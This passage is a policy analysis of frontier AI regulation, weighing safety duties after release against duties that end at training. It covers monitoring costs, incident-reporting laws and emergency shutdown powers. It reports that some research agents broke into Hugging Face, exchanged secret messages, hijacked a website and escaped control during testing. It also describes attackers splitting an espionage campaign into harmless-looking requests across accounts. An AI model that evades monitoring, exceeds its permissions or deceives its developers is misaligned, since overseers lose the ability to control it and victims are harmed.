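A made-up example shows why a single request reveals so little. Suppose one Larch account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. Among the accounts that send it, honest users still outnumber attackers by

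9,999 ÷ 3 = 3,333 to 1.

If Larch refused all such requests, it would turn away thousands of honest users for each attacker. Now suppose one account sends ten different requests of this sort, each an independent clue. The odds that it belongs to an attacker become

3^10 ÷ 9,999 = 59,049 ÷ 9,999 ≈ 6 to 1,

a probability of about 86%. But if the attacker spreads the ten requests evenly over five accounts, each account sends only two, and the odds for each fall back to about 9 in 10,000. The company then has to work out that the accounts belong together. Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it traced the operation.

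Testers could have found part of this weakness in advance by splitting a simulated attack into pieces and checking whether Claude would complete every one. Anthropic already knew from its evaluations that its models' hacking ability was doubling every six months, but it was struck by how quickly attackers used that ability on a large scale. No test before release could have revealed who the attackers would be or which organisations they would target.

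Training Claude to refuse every piece of an attack would also take a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, but the argument has some force because the company's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence. Detection during use was also limited, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and the group had taken data from some of its victims by the time the company understood the operation. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covered dozens of tracked groups, so the problem has not gone away.

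### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Longer exposure does not always mean more harm. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

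| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was tiny compared with the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's attitudes vary. Velez and colleagues conclude that most earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because researchers assigned people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in ordinary life.

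Over the eight weeks, however, the amount of persuasion people encountered depended on how often they happened to raise the policy with the chatbot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a slanted chatbot has little effect on users' views of a subject they rarely discuss with it. It is weaker evidence about someone like Brooks, who chose the subject himself and returned to it for weeks.

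Tests in single conversations find that AI is very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for charity. Their advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human reply speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Those limits are product settings, so a company could make its model less persuasive without retraining it.

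A developer who tested a model only in single conversations might expect far more harm than follows. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts strong persuasive effects in studies with the lack of evidence for such persuasion in the wild, and concludes that the study results do not carry over. That goes a little too far, since successful covert campaigns would be hard to notice. But it is a fair warning that tests before release can overestimate harm as well as underestimate it.

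### Who could have found and fixed each problem

The answers below are judgements based on the evidence above. For the lawsuits, the states' allegations are taken as true for the sake of argument.

| Case | Could a test before the model's release have found it? | Could different training have prevented it? | Who could act fastest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's instructions | No, because the faulty update came later | Partly, by making the model less ready to copy extremist posts | xAI, by disabling the bot and replacing the instructions |
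| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | Yes, with long test conversations | To a large extent, judging by OpenAI's October update | OpenAI, by switching sensitive messages to another model |
| Delusions and dependence alleged by the states | Partly, by simulating weeks of use by vulnerable people | Partly, by making the model less agreeable, but not by adding age checks | OpenAI, by changing memory and age settings |
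| The espionage campaign | The weakness, yes; the campaign, no | Only at a high cost to honest security work | Anthropic, by linking and banning accounts |
| Covert political persuasion | Yes, but single conversations would overstate the everyday effect | Partly, though an operator could add slanted instructions later | The chatbot's operator, unless it is doing the persuading |

In every case the company that runs the service could act fastest, because it controls the settings and can see the conversations. No company can do either for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The targets of an espionage campaign run with such a copy might be the first to notice it, and if a user talked to a private copy for weeks, only friends or family might notice that something was wrong.

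## Testing, monitoring and incident reporting after release

A company that runs a model as a service can usually act on a problem faster than anyone else, but a training-stage rule does not require it to act once the model is public, as a lifecycle rule does. A lifecycle rule needs someone to monitor how people use the model, a trigger for new tests, a duty to report serious incidents, and an authority that can restrict or withdraw the model.

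The FRONTIER Act has provisions on testing, monitoring and incident reporting after release, so it is a useful example even though it isn't law. The bill went to committee in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and was still there in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Monitoring use

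Before any law required it, many developers promised to keep testing their models after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine of the policies set out when the company will evaluate its models, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Nine describe conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. But all 12 policies allow for updates, so a company can change a commitment it no longer wants to keep.

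The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
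- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more of a model's life than a training-stage rule would, but none of its four layers involves reporting to the government, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

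Monitoring is expensive at scale. Suppose people use Larch 10 million times a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. That makes 10,000 false alarms a day. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the company needs

10,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 833 hours of review a day,

or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. The company could flag fewer conversations, but it would then miss more of the dangerous ones. The software also needs computing power. OpenAI's estimate for monitoring its models during training and tests was an extra 20% or so.

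Each false alarm may also mean that a stranger reads someone's private conversation about an illness or a divorce. The company can limit this by leaving more of the review to software, deleting records quickly, or promising some customers that it will store nothing. Each of these measures makes it harder to connect requests that look harmless individually, as Anthropic had to do when it traced the 2025 espionage campaign. The FRONTIER Act leaves this trade-off to developers. Outside assessors would judge a very large developer's "risk-monitoring", but the bill doesn't specify which uses a company must watch or how long it must keep conversations.

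If Larch's weights are open, its developer can't monitor users' conversations, but it can read other people's reports of misuse and look for modified versions of the model that people have published.

### What triggers a new assessment

The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing the weights, and adding a new feature. The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it calls for an assessment. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write more precise criteria.

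A substantial modification is one of several events that would create duties under the bill:

| Event | What must follow | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| A developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | A public report on its risk assessments and their results, no later than deployment | Every frontier developer |
| A year passes | An outside audit of whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
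| Six months pass, or less if the assessor decides | An outside assessment of whether the developer's precautions are adequate | Very large developers and their assessors |
| An assessor concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | A supplementary report within seven days | The assessor of a very large developer |
| A serious incident or substantial modification changes the risk | An extra assessment, if the Commerce Department asks for one | Very large developers or their assessors |

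The duty to publish a report is weaker than a duty to retest. The developer has to disclose the assessments it carried out under its own framework, which determines how thorough they are. A company with an undemanding framework could publish a report with little in it, although federal rules would set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks.

The definition also leaves a gap for updates that change the weights but not the product. When OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025, it replaced the model inside the same chatbot. Whether that changes how the model "is deployed" is debatable, so the duty to report might depend on whether the updated version counts as a new model. California's SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty by referring to a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer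 Protection's *SB 53* (2025), each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

Product settings fit the federal definition more easily. If OpenAI added the memory settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 to a product, it could reasonably treat them as a new feature. But if a customer built an equally good scaffold, OpenAI would have changed nothing and have nothing to report. The same is true when users learn to write better prompts. Only an assessment that happens whether or not the developer changes anything can reliably detect such gains.

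### Outside assessments every six months

The six-monthly assessments would apply only to very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue. A federally licensed assessor would examine the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to the risks it had found.

The assessor sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether those corrections are enough. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

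An assessment therefore need not repeat every capability test. The assessor might run its own tests, since it has to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to get a licence, but it could also rely largely on the company's results. Six months is also a long time between assessments at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and both launches could have fallen between two assessments. The supplementary reports would help only if the assessor learned of a new risk during that time.

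The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations also limits its coverage, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to act to cover those models.

#### Who chooses the assessor

Developers normally choose their outside testers, and the testers want to be invited back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended in November that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

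The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to be independent of the AI industry and let the government revoke their licences, but developers would still hire their own assessors. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade more organisations to carry out assessments, but it would also remove one reason to do them carefully.

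State laws differ on whether to require outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that lawmakers dropped mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before the bills became law. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, and annual audits start there in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

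California has since passed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027.

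### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Assessments on a timetable are too slow for emergencies, so most frontier AI laws also require developers to report serious incidents. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
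| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is in force |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, with a separate 24-hour report to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Bill |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. CSIS's summary of the state laws gives no reporting deadline for it.

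The EU code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. These deadlines are for a first report, which the developer can complete later.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. The FRONTIER Act would include any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not it hurt anyone, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If that was when its own alarm sounded on July 19, the report would have been due on July 22, a day after OpenAI's public announcement.

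One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the models' unauthorised activity in late May. If that activity already counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due more than a month before the break-in, and an official could have asked questions while there was still time to change the tests. A shorter reporting deadline would have helped much less.

All of these deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may look safer than one that searches its records. Anthropic found the break-ins by its own models only when it went back through its test records. Victims of an open-weight model may not know which developer to contact. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both let the public submit reports, which might catch some incidents that companies miss.

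### SB 53's first year

SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, but its reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, though the law sets the same high threshold for "catastrophic" as the federal bills. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

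Lawmakers chose this narrow wording deliberately. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, in order to address opponents' concerns. Near misses therefore went unreported, though they are often the most useful warnings.

KQED reports that the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The committee's description of the text suggests a narrower exclusion, which covers only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their ability to deceive OpenAI, so someone could argue that the models' secret messages were reportable. The state did not read the law that way.

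Mission Local adds that SB 53 didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned about these cases from company announcements and reporters. Outside researchers did much of the work of explaining the break-ins, but only because OpenAI chose to give them access.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair-competition and public nuisance laws (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had made public. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (NPR, *California sues OpenAI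 over hacking risks*, 2026). If the figure is right, an investigation after the fact revealed far more than the incident reports required by law would have.

There is no official count for the year yet. The state's emergency services office will start publishing annual reports in 2027, containing only anonymous, combined information. A low number in the first report would be weak evidence that little went wrong, because the definition leaves out most of the incidents known from 2026.

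*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that later policies can be better. The law made large developers publish their safety frameworks and report on new models, and it requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But it collected little about the year's most informative failures, which is a poor result by its own standard. The paper concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

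#### Proposed amendments

Newsom's panel recommended cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that companies must report. It also wants independent testing at every stage of "training, development, and deployment", according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Another proposal would extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom lawmakers removed from SB 53 before it passed.

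Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wants SB 53 strengthened to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. The monitoring would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it might not include a model that created fake identities online or took over a website without reaching any private data.

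None of these changes is law. California's legislators return on December 7, and a federal law like the FRONTIER Act could override some of what they pass.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

The Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could be narrow, for example covering only certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order can come first.
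2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary makes a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a final order.
4. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

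Violations would cost up to $10 million each, with every day counting as a separate violation, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final order, except on constitutional grounds. A company could lose its main product for weeks because of a mistaken judgement, and the time limits are the main protection against this.

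The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the government used an export control directive to block people who weren't U.S. citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Under the bill, the government would have to make findings and respect the time limits to restrict a model over such a risk again.

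California's panel proposed a similar power for the state. Under the proposal, as described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and investigate after every order. Shutdown requirements had lost support since the veto of SB 1047, according to CSIS's analysis, which runs to June 2026, but the break-ins that summer revived the idea.

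Neither power would do much about downloaded weights. By default, a federal order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger running an old copy of Larch at home. Even if it did, officials would first have to find the copy. The last chance for effective control is therefore before the weights are released, which is a good reason for the bill to treat their release as a substantial modification.

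### What medicine learns after approval

Drug regulators have long experience with products that pass demanding tests and later turn out to have unknown risks. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted later withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label), and FDA safety communications.

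| Event after approval | Number |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 3 |
| New boxed warning | 61 |
| Safety communication | 59 |
| Total | 123 |

These events affected 71 of the 222 products, or 32%. Half of the affected products had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval. Events were more common among products that the FDA had approved through its accelerated pathway or close to its legal deadline for a decision.

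The rule of three applies to drug trials too: 1,000 patients without a particular side effect can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000. The drug figures suggest that even a careful review before release leaves much to discover, and that withdrawal should be rare, since the FDA usually warned people and left the drug on sale.

However, the 32% figure does not indicate how many AI models will develop problems. It counts the FDA's actions, which depend on how closely the agency monitored the drugs as well as on how dangerous they were. The FDA also had to approve all of these products before they could be sold, and American law requires no such approval for frontier models.

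A model also changes as it gains tools and updates, while a drug's molecule stays the same. Attackers adapt to a model's safeguards in a way that side effects don't adapt to a doctor's precautions. Someone who misuses a model can harm people who have never used it, whereas a drug mostly harms the person who takes it. Many models will be obsolete within 4.2 years. But a popular model can be used more times in a day than a drug is in years, so common faults should appear much sooner.

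#### Approving changes in advance

Medical devices that use AI are a closer comparison, because their makers want to keep updating them. The FDA normally has to review each significant change before it reaches patients. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan instead. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

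Suppose a program looks for broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the updated version still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images. An update that scored 94% couldn't be released under the plan. Neither could one that made the program look for tumours, because that would be a new use.

The company behind Larch could have a similar arrangement. Regulators might agree in advance that it can adjust its filters every week if each new version passes a fixed list of tests, but that a new fine-tuning option or a release of the weights always needs a fresh assessment. This would make a duty to reassess modified models cheaper to follow and easier to predict. The Commerce Department could include a similar arrangement in its criteria for substantial modifications.

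Such a plan would work less well for Larch than for the X-ray program, which has one purpose and whose maker can measure how well it serves it. Larch writes letters, code and medical advice, so an update that passes every agreed test could still make it worse at something the tests don't cover, as happened when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer intends to make. Customers retrain general-purpose models and connect them to web browsers, which a hospital doesn't normally do with its X-ray software.

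## Arguments for and against ending safety duties at training

Regulators keep supervising drugs and medical devices after approving them, but frontier models differ enough from both that a legislator might want a developer's duties to end when training ends or at release. The people and groups discussed below want changes such as a single national rulebook or lighter duties for small firms. None of them has asked for a limit on when duties end, but several of their arguments would support one.

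### Who can fix a model

Before release, the developer holds every copy of the weights, the training data and the records of the training run. Any fault it corrects then is also corrected in every product later built on the model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies finding that AI developers tend to be the "least-cost avoiders", meaning they can prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else. Companies that operate a model can also reduce harm, but they can do less as models become more autonomous and as developers know more about them than operators do. On this view, the law should concentrate on the period when the developer has the most control.

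The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* that all core safety work happens during development, and that nobody can fix a biased or dangerous model at any other stage. Companies that only offer a model to users have neither its training data nor its weights. The June draft would stop states from regulating development, and ARI concludes that Congress should not do this.

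Neil Chilson's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* offers the best reply, though it responds to Bullock rather than ARI. It argues that operators can comply with most state AI laws through filters, instructions, product design or human review. ARI goes too far in saying that developers can comply with laws against chatbots encouraging self-harm only by training the model differently. OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a different model within weeks, and xAI dealt with Grok's outburst by replacing its instructions.

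But these measures work best on faults that show up in a single answer. Suppose an employer uses Larch to score job applicants out of 100, and Larch gives women two points fewer than equally qualified men. No single score looks wrong, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has nothing to block. The employer could find the gap by comparing thousands of scores, and could then correct for it or stop using Larch, but it couldn't find out why Larch does this or remove the cause. ARI's claim therefore holds for faults of this kind, except in open-weight models, which anyone with the skill can retrain.

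Even if ARI were right about every fault, its argument would support placing duties on developers, not ending those duties at release. People discover many faults only after release. If only the developer can repair the weights, ending its duties at release would excuse the only party able to repair them. Chilson's reply doesn't support ending them then either, because the company that trains a frontier model often runs the most popular product built on it, and so also controls the filters and instructions on Chilson's list.

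### Other arguments for a limit

#### Few firms and a clear end

A rule is easier to enforce when it covers few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, few enough for one official to know them all. If their duties also ended on a fixed date, each company would know exactly what it had to do for a model, and could move its safety staff to the next model without worrying about obligations on the last one.

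However, ending safety duties later doesn't increase the number of companies regulated, which depends on whom the rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves want duties that last. They would cover any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and would regulate its conduct as a whole, including its security, internal use of models and handling of research secrets.

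They compare drugs with banking. Once a manufacturer has shipped a drug, its later actions don't normally make that drug more dangerous, so regulators can concentrate on the product. A bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They consider frontier AI more like banking because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate models, and conclude that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". The comparison with banking suits a model that a company runs on its own servers. A downloaded copy is closer to the drug, since its developer can no longer make it safer or more dangerous.

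The end date may not be very clear in practice. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already make small updates to their models' weights almost every week, and researchers are working on models that would keep learning while people use them. Under the strict reading, a company that trained Larch a little every week would either restart its duties every week or be free of them while still training the model. A model that learned continuously would never reach the end of training.

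#### Sparing users and small firms

If developers do the safety work before release, the businesses that use their models might not have to. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the alternative with HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments if their AI systems influenced decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed both documents before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. According to the paper's summary, the bill exempted small businesses that use AI systems, though one of the paper's own examples is a small business.

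Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made a related argument in December, telling a panel that inconsistent state laws cost smaller businesses the most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

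A legislator can exempt these businesses without ending the developer's duties. The June draft did so with a revenue threshold, which the Future of Privacy Forum identifies as a difference from recent state laws. Schruers argues for a single set of rules, but that set could apply for a model's whole life. Congress may not create a single set at all. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal act does. States could then impose longer duties than Congress chose.

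Ending safety duties at training could also shift work onto small firms. If Larch's developer had no duty to look for faults after release, a hospital or shop that relied on Larch would have more reason to run its own checks. It would know less about the model than the developer does and have no access to the training data.

#### Existing law on use

A legislator could limit new safety duties to training and leave everything afterwards to laws that courts already understand. Fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal uses AI, consumer protection law covers deceptive products, and product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries. The White House recommended part of this approach in March 2026. States would lose the power to regulate AI development but keep their authority over fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to the National Law Review's *The White House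 Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

The same framework would stop states from holding developers liable when other people misuse their models. A state could prosecute someone who used Larch to defraud pensioners, but it couldn't make the developer pay, even if the developer had ignored months of complaints about the same fraud. The existing law that is supposed to take over after release would leave out the party best placed to prevent the fraud from happening again.

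Ball argues that prosecuting users may not be enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one, while the developer might have little or no obligation to make the next 10,000 harder. Ball considers it unjust to put that whole burden on the police and taxpayers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with some newly discovered risks without new powers specific to AI. This assumes that someone reports the harm to them. The report recommends a system for reporting harm after release for this reason, and also because it would show where existing powers fall short.

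#### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument for ending duties at release is strongest for open-weight models, because developers cannot keep downloaded copies safe, even if the law requires it. Legislators should therefore focus entirely on the decision to release.

This argument supports only the broad reading. A company decides whether to publish a model's weights after training it, so a rule that ended with training would expire just before the one decision that nobody can reverse. The argument also doesn't apply to models that a company runs on its own servers and can change or switch off.

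Developers of open-weight models can still help after release, for example by collecting reports of misuse and warning the public. In April 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the risks they added, but said this could change with the next generation. To know whether it has changed, someone has to keep studying how people use released models.

### Arguments against a limit

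#### Evidence that arrives after release

Developers learn a lot about a model from the people who use it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules set in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use. For some of these harms, nobody can list the possible outcomes or put a probability on them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. If that is right, longer testing before release won't always help, because testers don't know what to test for.

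A defender of the limit might answer that universities, journalists and regulators could gather this evidence instead of the developer by studying released models. The law could then require the developer to use their findings when it tests its next model. Frontier companies now release new models every few months, so they would soon apply what was learned from one model to the next.

This would work for faults that outsiders can see, but it would work badly for faults that appear only in private conversations, and it would not help people who keep using the older model. Outsiders also lack the means to test frontier models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway proposes a network of independent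 laboratories, with their own computers and stable funding, to test models before and after release. Such a network would strengthen the case for ending developers' duties at training, provided that the laboratories also got access to the developers' records.

#### Less reason to look

A company that owes nothing after release may prefer not to know about faults in its model. Suppose Larch's developer could search its records for a certain fault at a cost of $1 million. There is a 20% chance that it will find one, which would cost $10 million to fix and would otherwise cause $100 million of harm to other people. On average, the company would spend

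$1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million

to prevent

0.2 × $100 million = $20 million

of harm. The public would clearly want the search. But if the company never has to pay for the harm, it saves $3 million by not looking. A threat of lawsuits makes the search worthwhile only if the company expects to pay for more than 15% of the harm, since 15% of $20 million is $3 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a similar problem with laws that apply only to models with known dangerous properties. A developer could avoid such a law by not looking for those properties. Even a law that requires disclosure can produce very little information. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

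The best answer is that companies have other reasons to look. They want to keep customers and avoid scandal, and some care about safety for its own sake. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models and published what it found, although SB 53 did not require it to report them. This shows that a company may look without a legal duty, but it is weaker evidence that companies do so routinely, because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in.

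Lifecycle rules can discourage a company from looking for faults if they require it to report the faults it finds but not to search for them. Each discovery brings extra work and bad publicity, so the company has even less reason to look than it would with no reporting rule. A duty to report works properly only alongside a duty to monitor, even though monitoring costs money and reduces privacy.

#### Moving work across the line

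If duties stop on a certain date, a company can save money by doing risky work after it. Under the strict reading, the company behind Larch could declare training finished in March, complete its tests, and teach Larch to find security flaws in April as part of a "product update". Under the broad reading, it could release Larch to 50 friendly customers in March, keep changing it, and release it to everyone else in June. It could also leave the weights unchanged and add the new ability through a scaffold.

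Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would have a similar incentive to keep models just below a threshold for training compute. They list several ways to count the same training run differently. For example, a law might or might not include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that must be repeated. Regulators who suspected a trick would have to audit the company's training practices, which takes time and money without making the model any safer.

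Legislators could close some of these routes by defining training and release more tightly. Companies can also exploit the boundaries of any rule. A company might split itself in two to stay below a $1 billion spending threshold, and a lifecycle rule must define what counts as a substantial modification.

A company has far more to gain from postponing work until after release under a training-stage rule than under a lifecycle rule. The delay can free the work from safety duties altogether under a training-stage rule, while under a lifecycle rule it may change which report the company has to file or when.

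### Rules that cover only use

Some people favour the opposite limit, in which the law regulates how people use AI and leaves developers free to build models as they like. *Free to Build*, a commentary on AI policy from June 2026, finds this idea in three measures from that spring: a White House executive order on voluntary early access to models, the Great American AI Act and Colorado's new AI law. Colorado's 2024 law imposed risk management duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that requires disclosures and gives people a right to human review of important decisions. The description fits Colorado's new law well, but it is less accurate for the Great American AI Act, which would free developers from state rules but put them under federal ones.

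One argument for regulating only use is that the same model can write a love letter or a fraudulent email, and the law can judge the email without knowing how the model was trained. Developers remain free to experiment, and harmless uses go unregulated, however powerful the model is. Legislators also don't have to predict which training methods will prove dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the most serious risks don't come from the user's intentions. If a model deceives or blackmails the person using it, a rule addressed to that person makes little sense, because the model acquired the dangerous tendency during training and users have little ability to detect it. A use-only rule also misses harm caused by models inside the laboratory, such as when OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face while no customer was using them.

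Regulating use may not impose a lighter burden. HB 1709, which would have regulated use, could have covered millions of harmless tasks at a very large number of companies. Legislators who write rules for every use also have to imagine those uses in advance, and they risk banning good ones that nobody has thought of yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan still accept some rules on use, and Ball expects prosecution to remain the main way of policing crimes committed with AI.

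Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, condemned the Great American AI Act for taking away states' power to protect consumers, workers and children. *Free to Build* interprets this as a sign that the important safety obligations should apply to development. Like ARI's argument, that interpretation is weak because, although training matters a great deal, much of Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT concerns features that a company can change without retraining.

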